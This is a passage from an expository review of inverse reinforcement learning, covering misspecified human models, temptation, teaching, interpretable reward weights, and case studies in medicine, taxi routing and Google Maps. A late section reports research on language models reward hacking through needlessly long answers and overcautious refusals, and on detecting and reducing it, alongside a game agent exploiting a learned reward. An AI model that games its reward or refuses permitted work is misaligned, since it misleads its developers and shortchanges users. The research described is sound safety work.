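and concludes that a turn is as bad as two minutes. The observer is right about which road is better at both junctions. But if the probability of a jam rises to 0.3, the motorway takes 5.5 minutes longer than the back road and has three fewer turns. The back road is then better for this driver, and the observer would recommend the motorway.

Under all three rules, the observer also needs exactly the right discount factor and transition model to be sure of finding the best policies. Skalse and Abate later measured the size of the error and found that even the slightest mistake in either one can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

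Suppose a driver gains 4,000 from meeting a jam on the motorway and loses 1,000 from finding it clear. At a jam probability of 0.2, the two cancel on average, so an observer who assumes 0.2 can add both to any reward without changing the predicted behaviour. If the driver believes the probability is 0.21, the two add an average of 50 per trip, which outweighs everything else about the journey. As with the strange reward for lay-bys, an observer who considers only minutes and turns could never infer this reward.

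They also proved that two nearly identical policies can come from nearly opposite rewards. A driver who takes the motorway on 51% of trips behaves much like one who takes it on 49%, but the two prefer different roads. Skalse and Abate's measure treats the two drivers' rewards as very different because it ignores how strong a preference is.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured the error in the observer's model of how the demonstrator chooses by the *divergence* Σ π log(π/π̃), where π is the demonstrator's probability of taking each action and π̃ is the probability the observer's model assigns to it. The divergence is zero when the two agree.

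They began with a worst case for continuous actions, such as steering angles. Given any set of recordings, they can construct a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the observer's model, but whose reward is very far from the one the observer infers. This demonstrator strongly favours the recorded angles, within bands so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes. A real driver would be very unlikely to favour exactly the angles that the observer happened to record.

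For less contrived demonstrators, they proved that

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/κ) × average divergence

where κ measures how sharply the probability of the recorded actions falls as the parameters move away from their best values. The proof needs κ to be above zero. Roughly, as chocolate becomes more rewarding, someone who already prefers it must never switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that this holds for many natural biases, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

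They then derived limits on the divergence for particular errors. If the demonstrator's discount factor is γ₁ and the observer assumes γ₂, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. This grows in proportion to the error, but the multiplier can be enormous. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit is 400. For comparison, the divergence between a driver who takes the motorway on 80% of trips and a model that splits trips evenly is only 0.19. A limit of 400 is therefore no reassurance.

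The experiments are better evidence. In all of them, the inferred reward became more accurate as the observer's model of the demonstrator improved. In simulated grids, some demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping, and others overvalued a small reward nearby. In the Lunar Lander game, some simulated players misjudged the thrusters, and others were still learning to play. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. They then gave the observer a series of models that were increasingly close to this policy. However, each test had only one unknown number, the value of the goal in the grids or the position of the landing pad in the game. With more unknown weights, there would be more ways to mistake errors in the model for preferences.

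### Building the errors into the model

An observer who knows what kind of error to expect can include it in the model. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation, using *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1 and one step per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, they switch and take the $100. Under ordinary discounting, each extra day multiplies a reward by the same factor γ, so this reversal never happens.

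In the paper's main example, someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe, comes to a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Suppose the shop is three steps from the start and the cafe five, the discount rate k is 1, and a doughnut is worth 10. At the start the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so a walker who heads for the cafe must value the cafe at more than 15, since 15/6 = 2.5. At the shop door the doughnut is worth 10, so a walker who goes in must value the cafe, now two steps away, at less than 30. Someone who does both must therefore value the cafe at between 15 and 30. An observer who ignored temptation would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts, or moves at random.

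This walker is *naive*, because they didn't foresee the temptation. A *sophisticated* walker would foresee it and take a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues' algorithm calculates the probability of each possible combination of walker type, preferences, beliefs, discount rate and level of randomness. In one test the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the cafe once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the cafe, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same walks agreed. A version of the algorithm that didn't model temptation gave a higher probability to the walker preferring the doughnut shop.

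When people had seen the walker choose the cafe on earlier days, they rated temptation as the best explanation for the stop at the doughnut shop. Without that history, they more often suggested that the walker preferred that branch or didn't know that a nearer one was open, and the algorithm also ranked these explanations above temptation. But the walkers were fictional, so the experiments could test only whether the algorithm agrees with people's judgements, and those judgements may be wrong.

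A person's error can help an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so the observer cannot tell which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which lets the observer infer their preference.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that uncertainty can help in a similar way for simple yes-or-no decisions. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25% must mind getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Their choices reveal this threshold on days when the chance is near 25%, but not on days when sun or rain is certain. The proof covers some decision-makers who don't choose optimally.

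Demonstrators who are still learning make mistakes that change over time. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe a choice between two buttons, one of which usually gives an apple and the other a banana. If each button instead gives either fruit half the time, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who doesn't know this and gets an apple becomes more likely to press the same button again if they like apples, and more likely to switch if they like bananas.

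Giles and Chan also simulated learners in a grid of 25 squares, with 25 possible rewards. Learners revealed more about their reward than steady demonstrators did when both chose quite randomly, and less when both chose more carefully. But an observer who mistook a learner for a steady demonstrator learned almost nothing. After 181 recorded attempts, it gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. Observers who knew the demonstrator was learning usually did well, even with some details of the learning process wrong. Early attempts misled observers the most, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them.

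### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a complete list of human errors, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. They simulated demonstrators who gave in to temptation, planned around it, misjudged risks or looked only a few steps ahead. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two assumptions. In the first version, the observer knew the reward in some tasks, learned the planner from those, and used it to infer the reward in the others. In the second, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, and learned the planner and the rewards together.

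Learning the planner could produce better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this inaccuracy was far larger than the gain from learning. An observer with an exact planner and a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator did better than one that learned the planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

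In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid the planner. They collect examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, and train a neural network to predict the reward of any state directly from the behaviour. The demonstrator doesn't have to be trying to complete the task, so the behaviour could include gestures such as pointing. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. But if several rewards could lead to the same behaviour, the best prediction is still a compromise between them.

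On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, the method scored close to the maximum. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. So learning the errors from data, which worked poorly in 2019, now works well in simulation. But the observer has to know the true rewards in the training examples, and new demonstrators must behave like those in the examples. A researcher can meet the first condition by telling people what to do, as in Lunar Lander. That condition is harder to meet for the smoker, because the training data would have to include other smokers and a correct record of what each of them really wanted.

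### Acting and teaching

The classic method also assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. A person who knows that a robot is watching may work less efficiently to teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues observe in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher might also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone has left the pot on the heat too long.

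"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models this as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In one example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that paperclips are worth more, and if all such preferences are equally likely, its best response is to make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they get 1.00, which is 0.04 less. But a robot that expects teaching can then conclude that the two are worth nearly the same and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

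Teaching can help even a robot that runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In a navigation task with two areas of high reward, an efficient demonstrator went straight to the better one, and the robot learned little about the other. A demonstrator who planned the route as a lesson visited both, and the robot inferred a more accurate reward. But this teacher knew how the robot would interpret the route. An observer who mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour can be badly misled. If a driving instructor braked much too early to make a point, for example, such an observer would think the instructor was very afraid of other cars.

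Finding the best strategies for the person and the robot takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this computation by an exponential factor and also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the person still teaches, and the robot serves the person better by interpreting their behaviour as teaching.

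### Is there one reward to find?

The person who set out for the cafe and ended up with a doughnut wanted different things at different moments. Evans and colleagues treat the preference without discounting as the real one, but this is a normative assumption, and someone else could choose the preference the person had at the shop door. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even people's own accounts of their values can change with the order of an interviewer's questions.

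Spizzirri (2026) makes a deeper objection in *The Specification Trap*. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, there are no correct weights to discover, and a weighted sum misrepresents these values however much data the observer has. One response is to keep the values separate and rule out only policies that are worse than some alternative by every value. Spizzirri replies that a system still has to choose among the policies that remain. It can use hidden weights, choose at random, or ask a person every time, which isn't practical at scale.

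Another response is that the weights only describe choices. If a driver will accept up to 1.5 extra minutes to avoid a turn, the ratio of 1.5 summarises what the driver does, whether or not minutes and turns have anything deeper in common. As de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a utility function in economics is also just a numerical way to represent a ranking of preferences. On this view, inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences, which may differ from the basic rewards that gave rise to them. For example, someone who gets a flu vaccine may seem to find vaccination rewarding when they only want to avoid the flu.

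This answers Spizzirri's objection if the observer only wants to predict what people will do and their choices are fairly consistent. It is less convincing if the observer wants to choose on someone's behalf. Suppose many people are each torn between two very different careers, and a slightly higher salary in either would not settle the matter. They might split evenly between the two, and a softmax model would fit their choices by giving both careers the same value, so an adviser who relied on the model would tell each person to toss a coin.

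## Which features are offered, and whether the weights can be read as an explanation

Researchers often call the results of inverse reinforcement learning interpretable because a short list of features produces only a few weights, which are easy to read. Whether those weights explain the behaviour depends largely on which features are on the list.

### Weights as exchange rates

The driver at the two junctions had a penalty of 0.33 for a minute and 0.79 for a turn. Neither number means much alone, because its size depends on how consistent the driver is. But their ratio is 2.4, so the driver would accept up to 2.4 extra minutes to avoid a turn. Anyone can check this ratio by offering the driver a route that takes two minutes longer and has one fewer turn. The driver should take it slightly more than half the time.

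The ratio is a true exchange rate only if the features varied independently in the recordings and the list includes every important feature. The reader also has to know the units. If the observer measures time in hours instead of minutes, the penalty for time becomes 19.8, and time seems to matter 25 times as much as turns instead of less than half as much. The exchange rate is the same either way, since 0.79/19.8 of an hour is 2.4 minutes.

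Researchers often rescale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, as Abbeel and Ng did. Each weight then measures how much the evaluation changes between a feature's lowest and highest values. If trips last up to 40 minutes and have up to four turns, the driver's penalties become 13.2 for time and 3.2 for turns. If some trips had eight turns, the penalty for turns would double, although the driver's preferences would be the same.

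Even with known units, the feature with the largest weight doesn't always decide a choice. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who gives time twice the weight of fuel. A route through the city costs 1.8 in time and 2.0 in fuel, and a motorway costs 2.1 in time and 1.2 in fuel. The weighted totals are 5.6 for the city and 5.4 for the motorway, so the traveller takes the motorway even though it is slower.

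### Weights on named human values

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wanted to infer how much weight people give to values such as comfort and sustainability. These are harder to measure than time, so their approach first learns what each value means. Experts compare pairs of trajectories and judge how much better one serves a given value. A neural network learns a separate reward for each value from these judgments. A maximum entropy method then uses those rewards as features to find the weight that a particular person gives to each.

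They tested the method in two simulations. In one, a firefighter weighs professionalism against "proximity", which means saving lives at almost any cost. In the other, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, and weigh sustainability (using little fuel), comfort and efficiency (arriving quickly). These are some of the results:

| Simulation | Values | True weights | Recovered weights |
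|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | Professionalism, proximity | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 |
| Driver | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 |
| Driver | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 |
| Driver | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 |

The driver in the second row gives fuel no weight and gives efficiency twice the weight of comfort. According to the recovered weights, this driver cares somewhat about fuel and gives efficiency and comfort nearly equal weight. But the recovered weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties.

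Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that driving on fast roads in this network also tends to use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. The error would matter if the city built a fast road that took a lot of fuel to drive on, because a planner with the recovered weights would take into account fuel use that the real driver would ignore.

The firefighters probably had another advantage. They chose by a softmax rule, so even slight preferences changed how often they took each action, whereas the drivers always took the best route. In both simulations, the algorithm also had the demonstrator's exact policy, which an observer of real people would have to estimate.

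The method assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. If two people disagreed about this, the method could mistake their disagreement for a difference in how much they care about fairness.

### When a feature is missing

Suppose that every turn on the driver's usual roads is at a traffic light, and the observer records turns but not lights. The driver finds a turn only as bad as 0.4 minutes, but finds a light as bad as 2 minutes, on top of the time spent waiting. Each turn comes with one light, so the observer puts the cost of a turn at 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 minutes. In general, if each extra turn brings k extra lights,

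inferred cost of a turn = true cost of a turn + k × cost of a light

The inferred weights predict the driver's choices perfectly on the usual roads, and more trips on those roads would not reveal the mistake. But suppose the driver is offered two new routes, each five minutes shorter than the alternative:

| New route | Extra turns | Extra lights | Predicted share of trips | Actual share of trips |
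|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country lane | 4 | 0 | 18% | 75% |
| Straight high street | 0 | 4 | 84% | 27% |

In both cases, the observer is wrong about which route the driver prefers. Someone who read the weights as an explanation would also give the driver bad advice, such as looking for routes with fewer turns.

If most turns had lights but some did not, the driver would avoid the turns with lights more than the others. The weights would then fit some trips badly, which would give the observer a reason to look for a missing feature. Adding lights to the list would let the observer estimate separate weights for turns and lights, but only if the recordings included enough turns without lights or lights without turns.

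### Means and ends

The missing feature may be the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, an assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An observer who records what Alice eats but not her health would give vegetables a positive weight in both cases.

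Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how much harm this can do. An agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the means state, which has a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the end state, which has a large reward M, and then it returns to the waiting state.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves on earns 0.97 per step in the long run. Now suppose an observer infers a reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value, where value is the expected total of future rewards above the long-run average, with the waiting state's value set to zero.

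| State | True reward | Value | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 1.9 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the inferred reward, staying at the means earns 1.9 per step, while moving on earns about 1.0 because the agent then spends a long time waiting. An agent trained on this reward therefore stays at the means forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

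Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards can produce the error. In this approach, people choose between short trajectories, and the algorithm assumes they consider only the rewards within each one. If people also consider where each trajectory leads, and the trajectories are single steps from the same state, the learned reward can equal the value plus a constant.

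Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward learned from people. The player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

These proofs don't cover inverse reinforcement learning with a transition model. If the transition model and discount factor are correct, the observer can calculate how much of each choice is explained by later rewards and attribute only the rest to the present reward. The observer may still be unable to rule out potential-based shaping, but that leaves the best policy unchanged. Mixing value into the reward, by contrast, rewards the agent again for every step it stays in a state that is only a means to a later reward.

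The error can return if the observer underestimates how far ahead the demonstrator looks, as with the van owner who seemed to enjoy servicing. An agent trained on the inferred reward might keep servicing a van that doesn't need it.

The proof that a small share of value can be disastrous applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They acknowledge their exact definition of mixing reward and value is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

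### "What if" explanations of medical decisions

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, chose features that doctors might recognise as reasons. Each feature is a prediction of what would happen to the patient next under a given treatment. For a cancer patient with history h, the reward for treatment a is

R(h, a) = w₁ × predicted tumour volume + w₂ × predicted side effects

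Both weights are negative if the doctor wants to reduce both. A doctor who gives more weight to the tumour treats more aggressively.

The predictions have to come from medical records, which can be misleading. Doctors give more treatment to patients whose tumours are growing, and if those patients are also more likely to have severe side effects, the treatment can look more harmful than it is. Bica and colleagues use a neural network designed to correct for this. The correction works only if the records include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so it can fail when doctors respond to something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looks.

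A version of Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm uses the predictions to find the weights. Bica and colleagues first tested it on 10,000 simulated patients, with true weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over ten runs, their method came closest to these weights. A version that used a standard prediction model found the right trade-off but varied much more between runs. Another version, which ignored the patient's history, failed.

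The weight on side effects is 2.3 times the weight on tumour volume, but these weights apply to rescaled features. The original scales run up to 50 for tumour volume and 15 for side effects. If both start at zero, one unit of side effects on the original scales is as bad as 7.8 units of tumour volume.

Bica and colleagues then studied the records of 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The inferred policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for the other methods tested. The researchers note that the weights agree with medical guidelines, since a fever and a high white cell count are signs of a serious infection.

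This agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the doctors' true weights. A method that only found which measurements predict a prescription might also have picked out temperature and white cell count. Doctors presumably care about a fever mainly because it is a sign of infection, but a weight on temperature gives value to a normal temperature for its own sake. This does little harm when the only decision is whether to give antibiotics. If a planner with these weights could also prescribe a drug that lowers fever without treating the infection, it might choose that drug.

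Bica and colleagues offer the weights as a description of how doctors effectively behave, which a hospital could use to check its decisions or compare them with another hospital's. They don't claim that doctors calculate these predictions or use a weighted sum.

### When a neural network replaces the list

A neural network can learn a reward directly from images or text, so the observer doesn't have to list the features. But the network may have millions of parameters, and none of them measures how much of one feature the person would give up for more of another. Wehner (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, calls the learned reward function an uninterpretable black box.

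If the network's inputs are meaningful quantities, we can still calculate how much the reward would change if one of them rose slightly, though the result can differ from state to state. For example, a driver may mind the fortieth minute of a trip more than the tenth, so the number of extra minutes they would drive to avoid a turn depends on how long they have been driving.

Some researchers restrict the form of the reward instead. Wehner describes rewards written as decision trees and logical formulas, which are easier to read but can be less accurate. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to choose the actions, but defines the reward as a weighted sum of fixed behavioural features. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward as a computer program,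 then repeatedly change the code and keep the versions that explain the demonstrations better. They report accurate rewards in simulated robotics, grid navigation and phone tasks. A programmer can inspect such a reward, but different programs may fit the same demonstrations, just as different weights can.

Another approach leaves the network as it is and explains it with examples. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024) show the user two short trajectories that start in the same state, and the average reward the network gives each. Suppose a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving. The user might guess that the network penalises either swerving or getting close to the next lane. More pairs would help the user tell which.

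They tested this on a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from 1,000 demonstrations, then generated pairs of trajectories to explain it. A second neural network took the place of a human user. They trained it on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-designed features, and then had it predict the rewards of new trajectories.

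The best set of pairs came from a search for clear and informative contrasts, such as a large difference in reward between similar trajectories. Even with these pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation. Random pairs did much worse. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward was itself noisy, often giving different scores to apparently similar situations. They did not test the explanations on people, who might learn less from 800 examples than a neural network does, or might need far fewer examples.

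### Checking the reward with the demonstrator

A demonstrator who can understand an inferred reward may notice a mistake before anyone uses it. In *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog without a person, so the driver may be stopping for people, people with dogs, people or dogs, or any object in the road. A car that learned to stop only for people with dogs would not stop for a stray dog.

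One method starts with pairs of trajectories that the demonstrator has ranked, and fits a reward to the rankings. It then shows the demonstrator the reward in certain states and how much each feature affects it there. If the demonstrator rejects this explanation, the method shows them explanations of two other rewards that also fit the rankings. The demonstrator picks the one closer to what they meant, and the method updates the reward.

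When the reward is a weighted sum, such an explanation can be the list of weights. Mahmud and colleagues prove that if the pairs of explanations are random, log₂(1/(1 − x)) choices are enough on average to rule out a share x of the possible rewards, so seven choices are enough for 99%.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on five small simulated tasks. In several of them, features that always occurred together in the demonstrations occurred separately in new test situations. Every method was nearly perfect on the original demonstrations, but methods that used only the rankings did worse in the new situations. They tried up to 2,048 rankings, but extra rankings stopped helping after 128 for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks. Feedback on explanations improved the predictions in the new situations.

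In one task, the agent had to avoid lava, which never appeared in the demonstrations. Explanations that gave only the size of each feature's effect showed that lava mattered, but not whether the agent should seek or avoid it. Explanations that also gave the sign of the effect usually led to better rewards.

Mahmud and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's feedback is accurate. That assumption may be optimistic, since one reason to infer a reward is that people find it hard to put numbers on their priorities. Choosing between two explanations should be easier than writing one.

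In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants gave a robot new demonstrations to correct a faulty reward. When they first saw an explanation of the reward in terms of its features, the robot's performance improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. It fell by 0.018 when they had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had only seen examples of the robot's behaviour. The gain was small, and the explanations may not account for all of it, because the method also allowed for some demonstrations being more rational than others.

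### What a language model's training rewarded

The demonstrator can also be a language model. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from the comparisons to score answers as people would. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) points out that the learned reward is opaque and suggests studying it with inverse reinforcement learning.

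An opaque reward model is a problem because the language model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if people usually prefer thorough answers, the reward model may give high scores to any long answer, because length and thoroughness are correlated features, as turns and traffic lights are.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer what the training rewarded by comparing a language model's answers before and after it. They assume that

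P_after(answer) = P_before(answer) × exp(R(answer)/β) / Z

where β measures how strongly the training discouraged the model from changing, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If training raises the probability of one answer from 2% to 6% and leaves another at 2%, the first answer's reward is higher by β ln 3.

Treating a whole answer as a single action means the observer needs no look-ahead and doesn't have to account for potential shaping. The scale of the reward and a constant for each prompt remain unknown. Beigi and colleagues look for a reward that explains how the model changed, rather than trying to recover the exact reward the developers used.

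Calculating Z would require summing over every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network to pick out one answer by the trained model from among several by the original model. They use the score the network learns to give each answer as the reward.

At this point the reward is only another way of describing how the probabilities changed. To make it readable, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a neural network that breaks down another network's internal activity into a small number of active features from a much larger set. The reward then becomes approximately a weighted sum again:

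R(answer) = ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, and ωᵢ is its weight. Nobody chose these features in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one means from the answers that activate it most.

To find the features behind reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues collect a small set of answers that scored well for bad reasons. They flag a feature if it raises the reward for these answers and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal.

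Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking, including needlessly long answers and overcautious refusals. The correlation between the inferred rewards and the true ones was at least 0.89. Language models trained on the inferred rewards performed about as well as the originals in direct comparisons. More than 90% of the answers the method flagged as reward hacking really were. They then retrained the models to rely less on the flagged features, which reduced reward hacking and kept the models' other abilities within 3% of their original level.

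These results are stronger evidence than a plausible list of weights, because the researchers knew the true rewards and could test what happened when they changed the features. But the method requires examples of the problem it is meant to detect. If nobody has noticed a kind of reward hacking, those examples won't be available, and the feature behind it may look like any other part of the reward.

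## How well recovered weights match real people

Researchers who test a method on simulated demonstrators can compare the inferred weights with the true weights, which they chose. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so researchers can instead check whether the inferred weights predict choices the algorithm hasn't seen, match what people say about themselves, and lead to results people like when a machine acts on them. Weights can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a reward equal to the logarithm of a driver's policy predicts the driver's usual trips perfectly, but it doesn't match the reasons the driver would give for taking the motorway.

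Prediction is the easiest to test, since it needs only more recordings, and most of the evidence concerns it.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum entropy method on the same taxi trips as maximum margin planning. GPS devices had recorded the 25 drivers over more than 100,000 miles. The researchers matched the recordings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips, treating a long stop as the end of a trip. Taxi trips are hard to separate this way because a driver may stop for longer at a red light than to let out a passenger. The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403.

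The reward had 22 features. Five counted what the driver did at junctions: going straight on, left, right, hard left or hard right. The other 17 counted miles by type of road, speed range and number of lanes. All 25 drivers shared one set of weights. Given the start and end of each test trip, the methods predicted these routes:

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips that matched over at least 90% of their distance |
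|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Softmax choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum entropy weights matched about 730 more trips than the fastest-route rule did, and still missed almost half.

The improvement could have occurred even if the drivers cared only about time. The fastest-route rule estimated times from each road's speed category, so it ignored the time that drivers lose at turns and traffic lights. A driver who only wants to arrive quickly will avoid turning left across traffic, and the algorithm will then assign left turns their own penalty. Ziebart and colleagues supposed that drivers were trading off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but none of these was a feature, so each weight on a type of road could reflect any mixture of them.

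To make the weights easier to read, they converted them to seconds, counting a mile of interstate as 55 seconds, the time it takes at 65 miles per hour. On this scale, each road segment adds a fixed 1.4 seconds, on top of what its miles and turns add. A route with 50 more segments than another therefore has to make up 70 seconds elsewhere, which penalizes routes made of many short roads. These seconds measure how drivers weigh each feature against interstate driving, and equal real time only if drivers judge a mile of interstate purely by how long it takes.

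In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a richer model to the same drivers. It added reports of accidents, congestion and closures, collected every 15 minutes, and let costs vary with the time of day and between weekdays and weekends. It also gave each road segment its own feature to capture anything the other features left out. Predicted routes now shared 82.6% of their distance with the real ones, and 61.0% of trips matched almost fully. The fastest-route rule scored 72.5% and 44.0% on the same trips.

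Part of this gain may come from more data, since the researchers trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. A separate test shows more clearly what the traffic reports and times of day contributed. At 55,725 junctions where the driver had a choice, the model predicted the next turn correctly 91.0% of the time without this information and 93.2% with it, a reduction of about a quarter in errors. The best method that only looked up what drivers had done before at the same junction was right 86.2% of the time.

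### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues trained models with up to 360 million parameters on 110 million trips. They reported that route quality rose by 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers such as scooters. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still called this work the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning to a real problem.

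"Route quality" means the share of trips on which the predicted route exactly matched the one the person took. An average car trip covers about 100 road segments, and one wrong segment counts as a failure. The percentages are relative. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, or about one more trip in every 15. On a less strict measure, the number of segments in both routes divided by the number in either, the average rose from 69.1% to 72.1%. The figure for two-wheelers comes from nine test cities because worldwide data were unavailable.

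The comparison in each case was with the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for nuisances such as U-turns and unpaved roads. In the nine cities, Barnes and colleagues also compared rewards of different complexity. These are the results for cars, with the number of parameters in the worldwide version of each reward:

| Reward | Parameters | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
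| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Separate reward for each link in the road network | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate rewards together | 360 million | 50.3% |

The weighted sum achieved a little over a third of the total improvement, and it is the only one of the learned rewards that a person could hope to interpret. Most of the rest came from giving each link its own number. Such a number can reflect that drivers avoid a particular street, but not why, and it doesn't help predict how they would respond to a new street.

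Barnes and colleagues examined the largest rewards in each area and found that some compensated for errors in the map rather than reflecting drivers' preferences. The map of Nottingham wrongly marked one road as private because it has a gate, although nobody ever closes the gate. The algorithm offset this error by giving that stretch a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open where posts blocked it, and the algorithm gave it a large negative reward. These corrections help the program recommend sensible routes, but they aren't evidence of what drivers care about.

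Rawat and Rust write that the trips revealed trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Barnes and colleagues list features including predicted travel time, distance, road surface, speed limit and road type, but not safety or scenery. Any preference for scenic roads would therefore be hidden in the numbers for individual links.

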